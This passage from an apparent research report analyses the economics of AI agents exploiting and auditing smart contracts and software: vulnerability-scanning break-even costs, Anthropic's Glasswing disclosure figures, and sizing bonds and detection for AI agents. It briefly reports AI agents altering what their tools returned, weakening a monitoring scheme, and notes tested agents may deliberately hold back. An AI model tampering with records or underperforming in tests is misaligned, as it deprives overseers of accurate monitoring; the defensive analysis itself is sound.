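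- Attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in PaperCut's print servers, in a campaign that began four days after the flaws became public in August. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that the attacker probably used AI to build and test the exploits, so this remains an inference.
- In November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an AI tool meant for authorised security testing, since at least August. South Korean financial institutions were among the victims.

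Overall counts of exploited flaws are at best weak evidence that AI agents are involved. Google counted 141 from January to August 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. It thinks most of the growth came from one-days and that AI tools may have made these easier to exploit. But the number of flaws disclosed each month also more than doubled between January and August, so attackers had many more to choose from.

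### Why missing proof is weak evidence

A blockchain records the transactions that carried out a theft, but not how the thief found the flaw. A person and an AI agent that found the same flaw could produce exactly the same transactions. The exploit's compiled code may be public too, but compiling removes the comments and most of the names that might suggest a model wrote it.

Suppose that P is the chance of AI use before anyone looks for traces, and d is the chance that AI use would leave a trace that becomes public. If no trace appears, and there are no false alarms, the chance falls to

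P × (1 − d) / (1 − P × d)

If P is 50% and d is 5%, the result is 49%, so finding no trace in one theft barely changes the estimate. If d were 80%, as it might be if investigators had the thief's computer, the result would be 17%.

A lack of traces is stronger evidence against widespread AI use when it holds across many thefts. Sypalo and Syrotin counted 224 hacks in the first half of 2026. If half of them had used AI and each of those had a 5% chance of leaving a public trace of it, the chance of seeing no traces would be about 0.3%. With a 1% chance each, it would be 32%. The absence of documented cases is therefore good evidence only if investigators would notice and publicly report AI use in at least a few per cent of the thefts that involved it, and nobody has measured that rate.

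The documented cases also overrepresent attackers who were careless or used a monitored service. Google found exploit_agent because its operator left a server exposed. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it could ban only the Claude users it caught. A careful thief who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no provider logs and may never appear in such reports.

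## Do AI auditors or AI attackers gain more?

AI agents that could help a thief can also find flaws for the people whose money is at risk. An owner who scans new code before releasing it should gain at least as much as an attacker with the same tools. Attackers have the advantage when nobody can fix the code or when the fix comes too late. In data from 2026, defenders found flaws much faster than they repaired them.

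### A race with equal tools

Gervais and Zhou's race between an attacker and a defender with equal tools, which each side wins half the time, also gives the defender's profit. Each scan costs c, and a share ρ of contracts has a flaw worth V. The attacker takes all of V, while the defender is a bounty hunter who earns a share b of it. Their expected profits per scan are

attacker: ρ × V / 2 − c

bounty hunter: ρ × b × V / 2 − c

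Each side breaks even where its profit is zero:

attacker: V = 2 × c / ρ

bounty hunter: V = 2 × c / (ρ × b)

If a scan costs $3, one contract in 1,000 is flawed and a bounty pays 10% of the exploit's value, an attacker breaks even when the exploit is worth $6,000 and a bounty hunter when it is worth $60,000. If flaws are ten times rarer, both thresholds rise tenfold, so the bounty hunter's is still ten times the attacker's.

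Attackers' advantage over defenders grows when each side spends its earnings on more scans. A $100,000 exploit pays for about 33,000 scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw pays for about 3,300. Gervais and Zhou conclude that attackers would dominate unless bounties approached the full value of the exploit or defenders' costs fell about tenfold.

The model overstates the attacker's gains because it counts everything they steal, and thieves rarely keep it all. If the attacker keeps 80%, the threshold rises only to $7,500. Legal risk can raise it much more. An attacker who values the legal risk of each theft at $100,000 needs an exploit worth $106,000, which is more than the bounty hunter needs. The tenfold gap therefore applies mainly to attackers who don't fear prosecution, such as state-backed hackers.

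### What an owner saves

The model leaves out the contract's owner, who has more to gain from a scan than a bounty hunter does. An owner who finds a flaw saves V, not a tenth of it. Before launch the contract holds no money for anyone to steal, so the owner doesn't have to win a race either. The expected gain is ρ × V − c, and the owner breaks even at

$3 / 0.001 = $3,000

The table applies the same costs and the same incidence rate to several kinds of scanner.

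| Who scans | Expected gain per scan | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, before launch | ρ × V − c | $3,000 |
| Owner, after launch, racing an attacker | ρ × V / 2 − c | $6,000 |
| Attacker, racing a defender | ρ × V / 2 − c | $6,000 |
| Developer who bears 10% of any loss, before launch | 0.1 × ρ × V − c | $30,000 |
| Bounty hunter, racing an attacker | 0.1 × ρ × V / 2 − c | $60,000 |

An attacker with no competition would also break even at $3,000, so the owner's scan before launch pays for itself on every contract worth scanning for an attacker with the same tool. On a contract that will hold $1 million, a $3 scan saves $1,000 on average, assuming that someone would otherwise exploit any flaw it finds.

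The developer's row is less encouraging because many contracts hold other people's money, and an anonymous developer may lose little when a thief takes it. That developer has a fifth as much reason to scan as an owner racing an attacker for their own money.

False alarms can also cost far more than the scan. Suppose one scan in 20 raises a false alarm, and dismissing each one takes $500 of an engineer's time. The average cost of a scan then rises from $3 to $28, and the owner's break-even value rises from $3,000 to $28,000. Auditors of smart contracts can mostly avoid this problem, because A1 reports a flaw only when it has a script that makes money on a copy of the blockchain. There is seldom such a clear test for ordinary software.

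A single scan also misses some vulnerabilities. Suppose the owners of the 36 contracts in A1's test had each run o3-pro once before launch and fixed whatever it exploited. Going by o3-pro's two actual runs, they would have fixed 18 contracts. An attacker who then ran o3-pro once would have exploited five of the other 18, compared with 21 contracts if the owners had done nothing. The owners could lower the number still exploitable by paying for more runs.

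Manuel Aráoz argues that defenders must fix every flaw while attackers need only one. Suppose a contract has five flaws, the owner finds each with 90% probability and an attacker finds each with 50% probability. If their successes are independent, the attacker has a 23% chance of finding at least one flaw the owner missed. But people with the same tools tend to miss the same flaws, as o3-pro's two runs did, so the real chance is lower. So the asymmetry is real but smaller than it looks when both sides have the same model, and it grows when attackers get a better one, because they can then find flaws that the owner's scans could not.

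### How quickly thieves arrive

After launch, an owner has to find and fix a flaw before a thief uses it. Gervais and Zhou measured how much time owners had by replaying 19 past exploits at earlier points in the blockchain's history to find when each flaw appeared.

The reported 6–21% success rates for scans that start a week late are the chance of finishing in time multiplied by the chance that the agent can exploit the flaw at all. Dividing each model's rate by the share of its runs that succeeded gives the chance of finishing in time, which is about 39% for all six models. The table shows this calculation for o3-pro, which succeeded in 54.2% of its runs.

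| Delay before the scan starts | In time and successful | In time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 45.3% | 84% |
| 6 hours | 38.1% | 70% |
| 12 hours | 30.0% | 55% |
| 1 day | 27.0% | 50% |
| 3 days | 24.0% | 44% |
| 7 days | 21.0% | 39% |

Most of the loss from a week's delay comes in the first day. According to the paper's text, half of the attack windows lasted longer than 24 days. If so, an agent that started a week late would still be in time for at least half of the attacks. The table fits only if the figure is 24 hours. An owner who checks for new flaws once a week would be well ahead of half the thefts if the figure is 24 days, but too late for half of them if it is 24 hours.

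The sample includes only flaws that thieves exploited, so it doesn't show how long a typical flaw survives. It also reflects the attackers of 2021 to 2025, and Gervais and Zhou warn that past windows would no longer apply if attackers had A1 too. A1's average run took from about six minutes with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 34 minutes with o3-pro, so an attacker who watched for new contracts could strike within an hour of launch. Xiao and colleagues also expect the time between launch and exploitation to keep shrinking as scanning gets cheaper.

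### Finding a flaw with nobody to warn

Finding a flaw first helps only if someone can act on it. Xiao and colleagues' agents found the fee flaw in the token-launching service four days before a thief used it. But the researchers couldn't find a way to contact the developer, a common problem on blockchains because many developers are anonymous.

The developers of the contract with the rewards flaw had left contact details in the source code, but they didn't reply either. A white hat rescued the money from that contract, so neither owner fixed anything.

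Gervais and Zhou's model would count the four-day case as a win for the defender. A more realistic version multiplies the bounty by r, the chance that the owner responds and pays:

bounty hunter: ρ × b × V × r / 2 − c

If owners respond to half of the reports, the bounty hunter's break-even value doubles to $120,000. If nobody owns the contract, nobody responds to reports, so no exploit is large enough to justify the search unless the bounty hunter is willing to work for free.

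### AI auditors at work

Test results differ on whether agents are better at attack or defence. In EVMbench they did best at exploiting flaws, and in BountyBench the commercial coding agents did best at fixing them. OpenAI suggests the EVMbench result arose because an attacking agent has a clear goal and keeps going until the money is gone, while an auditing agent sometimes stops after finding one flaw, and a repair has to leave everything else working. OpenAI had no reliable way to tell whether the agents' extra findings were real, so its detection scores don't measure false alarms.

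Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives better evidence on that question. In April 2026, it began giving about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, and several reported finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, and its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

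Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and pays six outside security firms to check the findings. By 2 November, according to the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws and judged 94.2% of the reviewed ones to be real. Several details make this less impressive than it sounds:

- The 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.
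- The firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to the most serious ones.
- Anthropic sent 63% of its reports straight to maintainers without this outside check.
- The model tends to overrate severity. In May, reviewers confirmed that 90.6% of 1,752 flaws it had rated high or critical were real, but only 62.4% deserved that rating.

The maintainers of curl had a much worse experience with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service that sends findings to open-source projects without human review. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that curl had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. Curl decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. This is a single project, and people had been searching its code for bounties since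 2019, so serious flaws may be unusually rare there. Still, a project that gets mostly false or trivial reports has to spend time reviewing them, which the 94.2% figure doesn't reflect.

### Repair is the bottleneck

The table compares the November dashboard with the version from 22 May. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May version on a security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

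| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws almost tripled. Maintainers fixed about 23 a week over this period, and at that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic removed duplicates from its November totals and may miss fixes that maintainers release without an announcement.

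In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them by then, so the average presumably leaves out slower repairs that were still unfinished. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Owners who scan their own code seem to do better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they do better than open-source projects largely because companies fix their own code, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers. This fits the break-even table, where the owner has more at stake, although neither figure measures how many flaws remained.

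Figures from October suggest that large organisations have a backlog too. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the total was over 135,000 with Anthropic's own findings, and that organisations had released some 9,300 patches, about one for every 15 flaws. The share of flaws repaired could be quite different, because one patch can fix several flaws and the data come from only 33 organisations.

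In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger in November, 15 more than in September. The ledger probably understates progress, because the dashboard shows 629 fixed flaws, nearly three times as many, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic.

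Two of VulnCheck's other criticisms are weaker. Anthropic defines a ledger duplicate as a flaw that it had listed twice, but VulnCheck treats a jump in these duplicates, from two to 1,670, as a sign that other people had found the flaws first. VulnCheck also notes that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and doubts that the rest are much use to them. But attackers would also have exploited few of the flaws if defenders were fixing the dangerous ones in time.

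Anthropic sees other people finding the same flaws it finds more often. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that, from January 2027, the company will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90. Anthropic argues that AI helps people fix and rediscover flaws faster. If someone else has a 10% chance of finding a flaw each month, the chance over three months is 27%. At 40% a month, it is 78%, so keeping the flaw secret for 90 days gives users little protection.

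With a shorter disclosure deadline, attackers may learn of flaws before maintainers fix them. Anthropic was already holding serious reports that had passed the old 90-day deadline. It will negotiate longer deadlines for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet standards, but it makes no general exception for overworked volunteers. A shorter deadline helps users if it speeds up repair or if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway, but otherwise it helps attackers.

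### Proving that code is safe

Developers can avoid some of this backlog with formal verification. They write a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated requirement for every possible input, rather than searching for flaws. According to CryptoPotato, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argued in May 2026 that AI could make crypto systems more secure this way because developers can use it to write both the code and the proofs.

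When a model writes a proof that code meets a requirement, a separate program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the model. A proof also rules out every flaw that would break the requirement, including flaws nobody has thought of. This would remove much of the advantage attackers have from needing to find only one flaw. For example, nobody could have proved that calling the rewards estimator leaves all balances unchanged, because it credited its callers with tokens.

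But a proof covers only what the developers thought to require. The developers of the sgETH contracts might have proved that only an administrator can let someone create tokens, which was true but wouldn't have helped, because anyone could become an administrator. A proof about a lending contract may assume that its price feed is accurate, and no proof about code stops thieves from deceiving staff. Proofs would therefore help most with new contracts that have simple, well-understood rules. For an old contract that can't be changed, a failed proof might reveal a flaw that nobody can fix.

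### When each side gains

With equal tools, the defender wins if

time to find + time to fix + time to install the fix < attacker's time to find and exploit

Scanning a contract before launch lets its owner look for flaws before an attacker can exploit them. After launch, an owner with an emergency stop can protect the money before the repair is ready. If finding the flaw and stopping the contract took one day in total, the owner would have been in time to prevent about half of the thefts in A1's sample. If it took two weeks, the owner would have been in time for fewer than 39%.

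Users of ordinary software also take time to install a fix, and attackers can study the fix in the meantime. A company that updates its own servers can avoid most of this delay, but a printer manufacturer can't. If nobody can change a smart contract, users can only protect their money by withdrawing it, and a public warning also alerts thieves. Attackers can search these contracts again with each new AI model and exploit what they find, but the owners can't fix the flaws as owners of upgradeable contracts can.

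Early access to a model can help defenders, but only if they patch flaws before attackers get a comparable model. Six weeks after Glasswing began, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws reported to them. When Anthropic expanded the project in June, it planned to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and distributing the patches.

Subsidies can help cover the cost of searching. OpenAI has committed $10 million in API credits to defensive work, which would pay for about 3.3 million scans at A1's price of $3 each. That could offset the bounty hunter's disadvantage on many contracts. However, more scans would also give maintainers more reports to check, so paying for their time may now do more good than paying for scans.

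## How should limits set against human attackers be revised?

Designers usually size a bond by how much money passes through the system. To account for capable agents, they could instead start with how much such an agent takes in a test, then adjust for losses when cashing out, improvements in models during the bond's life, and the assets within reach. The forecast of future models is the least reliable part of this estimate. In the example below, two published growth rates give results that differ tenfold.

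### How designers set the limit now

The method in Symbiotic's *Modeling Target Stake Requirements in Proof-of-Stake and Restaking-Based Networks* (2025) is a good example. Symbiotic runs a platform that supplies blockchain networks with collateral, and the method estimates how much stake each network needs for the cost of corruption to exceed the profit. It divides the profit into two parts:

- Gains inside the protocol, for example from reordering transactions or forging proofs. The designer estimates these from the average value that users transact in a set period.
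- Gains outside it, for example from betting on price movements or draining a bridge that relies on the network. These are hard to measure, so the designer multiplies the inside gains by a factor for the network's exposure.

In outline, the formula is

target stake = inside gains × exposure factor / strength of the defences

The strength of the defences covers the share of stake that an attack requires, the slashing rules and the network's general security. Suppose users transact $1 million in an average period, the exposure factor is 2, and attackers need a third of the stake and lose that entire third. The target stake is then $6 million. Symbiotic's examples give oracles much larger targets than sequencers (services that put transactions in order), because more of an oracle attacker's profit would come from outside markets.

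This formula includes nothing about the attacker, so it in effect assumes that any attacker can take everything users transact in an average period, scaled up for outside gains. That overestimates what a novice could take, but a capable agent might take more by waiting for a busy period or by finding a flaw that exposes money users deposited months ago.

The minimum cost of an attack needs less revision than the maximum profit. *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, from a16z crypto, bounds the two separately, so a designer can update one without the other. A better AI model raises the profit but doesn't change how much stake a convicted attacker loses.

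### What papers on bonding AI agents assume

Recent papers on bonds for AI agents have much the same gap. They generally derive the possible gain from the market or the job, or leave someone else to supply that figure.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, study an agent that can cheat its customers and start again under a new name. The agent handles a volume of business v and can steal a share θ of it. If it loses a stake worth a share κ of the volume and pays r to rebuild its business, cheating brings in

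(θ − κ) × v − r

An honest agent earns a fee f on each dollar of volume but pays a cost a for each dollar it locks up as stake. Leaving aside r, the cost of good service and future business, the stake removes the temptation if

κ > (θ − f) / (1 − a)

With θ at 20%, a 2% fee and a 1% cost of locking up money, the stake has to exceed 18.2% of the volume. If a more skilled agent could steal 60%, the stake would have to exceed 58.6%. But Gatta and colleagues treat θ as a feature of the environment, so their model doesn't adjust it for the attacker's skill.

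*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes an economy in which agents stake money on each task. It sets the gain from cheating at 7.5%, 25% or 100% of the mission's value, depending on the task's risk level, so the gain is the same for a novice and an expert on the same task. The 100% figure is cautious unless the task gives an agent access to more money than the mission is worth.

Other papers need an outside estimate of the gains or losses from misbehaviour. *Economic Security of Multiple Shared Security Protocols* (2025) uses a single fixed profit from corruption for the service it models. *BE-CTDE* (2026), which covers groups of learning agents that put down deposits, takes the extra gain from misbehaviour as an input. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment standard that combines escrow, collateral and underwriting, but leaves the estimate of losses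 to separate risk models. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing resources and forfeit them for violations, but leaves the details to future work.

Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, considers operators who might declare a reliable model to get better terms and then deploy a worse one. Chen designs a schedule of penalties under which an operator never does better by lying than by telling the truth. A thief, however, would have reason to declare a weak model, because that would justify a small bond. Bonds should therefore reflect the strongest model an operator could obtain, whatever the operator declares.

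### A revised estimate

An estimate that accounts for the attacker's skill could take this form:

gain = the smaller of A and M × k × 2^(D / T)

- M is what the strongest available agent takes in simulation at a stated budget. The agent should have the same access as the bonded party, such as an oracle operator's keys, and instructions to take as much as it can.
- k is the share of this money that an attacker would keep. An earlier example put it at 40%, but half of the simulated value was lost to the risk that someone else would use the flaw first. An insider who alone can report a false price doesn't face that risk, so about 80% would be more suitable.
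- D is the number of months the bond has to last before the designer can test again and collect more money.
- T is the number of months in which agents' revenue doubles.
- A is the value of all the assets an attacker could reach.

Suppose an agent takes $50,000 in the test, an attacker would keep all of it, and the bond has to last six months. If revenue doubles every 1.3 months, as Xiao and colleagues found for 2025, the gain at the end is

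$50,000 × 2^(6 / 1.3) = $1.2 million

With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it is about $121,000. That doubling time is the UK AI Security Institute's figure for the length of cyber tasks, used here only as a slower comparison.

If an attacker could reach only $400,000, that cap replaces the $1.2 million. The table applies the same cap to bonds of different lengths.

| Bond's life | Revenue doubles every 1.3 months | Revenue doubles every 4.7 months |
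|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $85,000 | $58,000 |
| 3 months | $248,000 | $78,000 |
| 6 months | $400,000 (uncapped: $1.2 million) | $121,000 |
| 12 months | $400,000 (uncapped: $30 million) | $293,000 |

Over six months, the choice of trend matters much more than measurement error. A test that missed half of the money would change the uncapped result by a factor of two, while switching trends changes it by a factor of ten. Lowering k from 100% to 80% reduces the two six-month figures only to about $980,000 and $97,000. Neither trend is reliable for this purpose, since a few rich contracts drove the faster one, and the slower one doesn't measure revenue.

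Shortening the bond's life helps more than trying to improve the forecast. Over one month, the two trends differ by less than 50%. A designer who tests every month and can demand more money would therefore depend much less on the trend, although D must also include the time needed to collect it. Even monthly tests leave some risk, because a new model may exploit a flaw that earlier ones missed.

The designer could also ignore the forecast and plan for the full $400,000, which is safer if participants can afford it. This would cover $279,000 more in possible gain over six months than planning for the slower trend.

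### Allowing for detection

Because some cheats escape, a bond that the system takes with probability q has to exceed

gain / q

There is some experimental evidence on q. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent's provider makes specific promises, for example that the agent will email only approved recipients, and deposits money to back them. Software records what the agent does with its tools and stores fingerprints of the record on a blockchain, so that later changes can be detected. A user who notices a violation files a claim, and an independent verifier checks the record. If the provider fails to produce a matching record within three days, the user wins the claim.

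In tests on three benchmarks, the scheme detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. Clearer records of what users had authorised and what agents had done raised this to 79.8%. The table shows the bond each rate would require.

| Gain to deter | Bond at 63.6% detection | Bond at 79.8% detection |
|---|---|---|
| $121,000 | $190,000 | $152,000 |
| $400,000 | $629,000 | $501,000 |

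A capable thief would probably be harder to catch than the agents in these benchmarks, because the thief could study the rules and look for misconduct that the rules don't cover. The scheme also assumes that the agent can't tamper with the recording software. The paper cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. An attacker's skill can therefore lower q as well as raise the gain. If it lowered q to 40%, deterring a $400,000 theft would require a $1 million bond.

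False alarms are a problem too. With the clearer records, the false-positive rate was 7.4%. If each false alarm cost an honest operator a $501,000 bond, the average loss would be about $37,000 per run, which few services could afford. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an operator who might lose the bond anyway has less reason to stay honest. With a false-alarm rate q₀, the bond has to exceed

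gain / (q − q₀)

For a gain of $400,000, this raises the bond from $501,000 to $552,000. A system with bonds this large would need a way to correct mistakes before taking the money.

Taking only part of the bond makes it much larger. Ruan and Zhang's system takes 33% of a cheat's stake. They put detection at 80.5%, based on assumptions and not on tests. Three agents perform the same task, each has a 12% chance of being malicious, and each honest one has a 50% chance of noticing the misconduct. If two or more collude, they always escape. To protect a $100,000 mission, each agent has to stake at least

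$100,000 / (0.805 × 0.33) = about $376,000

Ruan and Zhang recommend tripling the minimum stake to allow for errors. Taking the whole stake would reduce the minimum to about $124,000. They also point out that no stake can deter misconduct the system cannot detect.

### Defenders can remove some of the gain

One objection to the revised estimate is that defenders will use the same agents to find and fix flaws, so the possible gain may not grow. For flaws in code, this is a good reason to scan and repair the system before measuring M. But if the repairs succeed, the agent may take nothing in the test, and the forecast will then be zero at any growth rate. That forecast can't be right, because the next model may find flaws this one missed.

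Testing two generations of models would avoid this problem. The designer could take a private copy of the system, fix everything that a six-month-old model can exploit, and then see how much the newest model can steal. If it steals $50,000, that directly estimates how much six months of progress added to the possible losses from this system, without relying on a trend from other contracts. A single comparison would still be noisy, and the next six months might bring more progress than the last.

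Fixing code can't remove gains that come from a party's legitimate powers. An oracle operator has to be able to report prices, so a code fix won't remove its ability to report a false one. Better agents could make false reports more profitable by finding better trades to combine with them.

### A test result is a floor

The tested agent may also do worse than a real attacker's agent because it deliberately holds back, refuses for safety reasons or lacks a useful tool. M is therefore a lower bound, like a success rate from a single test, and a designer should use the highest result from several models, budgets and scaffolds.

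As a further check, testers could plant a flaw of known value in the private copy. If the agent takes only $20,000 of the $100,000 available from that flaw, the $50,000 it takes from the rest of the system probably also understates what it could take. This check would miss an agent that recognised the planted flaw and tried hard only there.

Growth could be slower than either trend, so the forecast isn't a lower bound. In the example, the designer knows only that an attacker could take at least $50,000 now, under test conditions, and at most $400,000 at any time.

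### Large bonds exclude honest parties

Ruan and Zhang calculate that locking up $376,000 as a bond for one day costs an honest party about $103 at 10% a year, while running the agent costs a dollar at most. They warn that this may leave the work to well-funded incumbents. At the same rate, the $501,000 bond in the example costs about $25,000 over six months, compared with $7,600 for the $152,000 bond.

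Other papers also note this problem. *The Cost of Secure Restaking vs. Proof-of-Stake* (2025) treats a small total stake as a reasonable goal because locked money has other uses. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) includes in its future work a check that stakes don't exclude any type of agent. In Gatta and colleagues' model, staking also makes honest work less profitable, which can affect how much effort an honest agent puts into its service.

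Ruan and Zhang suggest that small operators could pool their stakes. Pooling makes the bond affordable but weakens it as a deterrent. If ten operators share a $501,000 bond equally, one who cheats loses only about $50,000 unless the others can recover the rest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that firms run by agents must post collateral or buy insurance to be credible. Insurance can also weaken deterrence, because the insurer's payout compensates the victims without necessarily costing the cheat anything.

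Reducing the assets an attacker can reach is usually the better option. If a withdrawal limit kept any theft below $100,000 until someone could intervene, the bond required at a 79.8% detection rate would fall to about $125,000, and locking it up for six months would cost about $6,300. The limit would inconvenience honest users, but it would keep working however quickly agents improved, unless they found a way around it.
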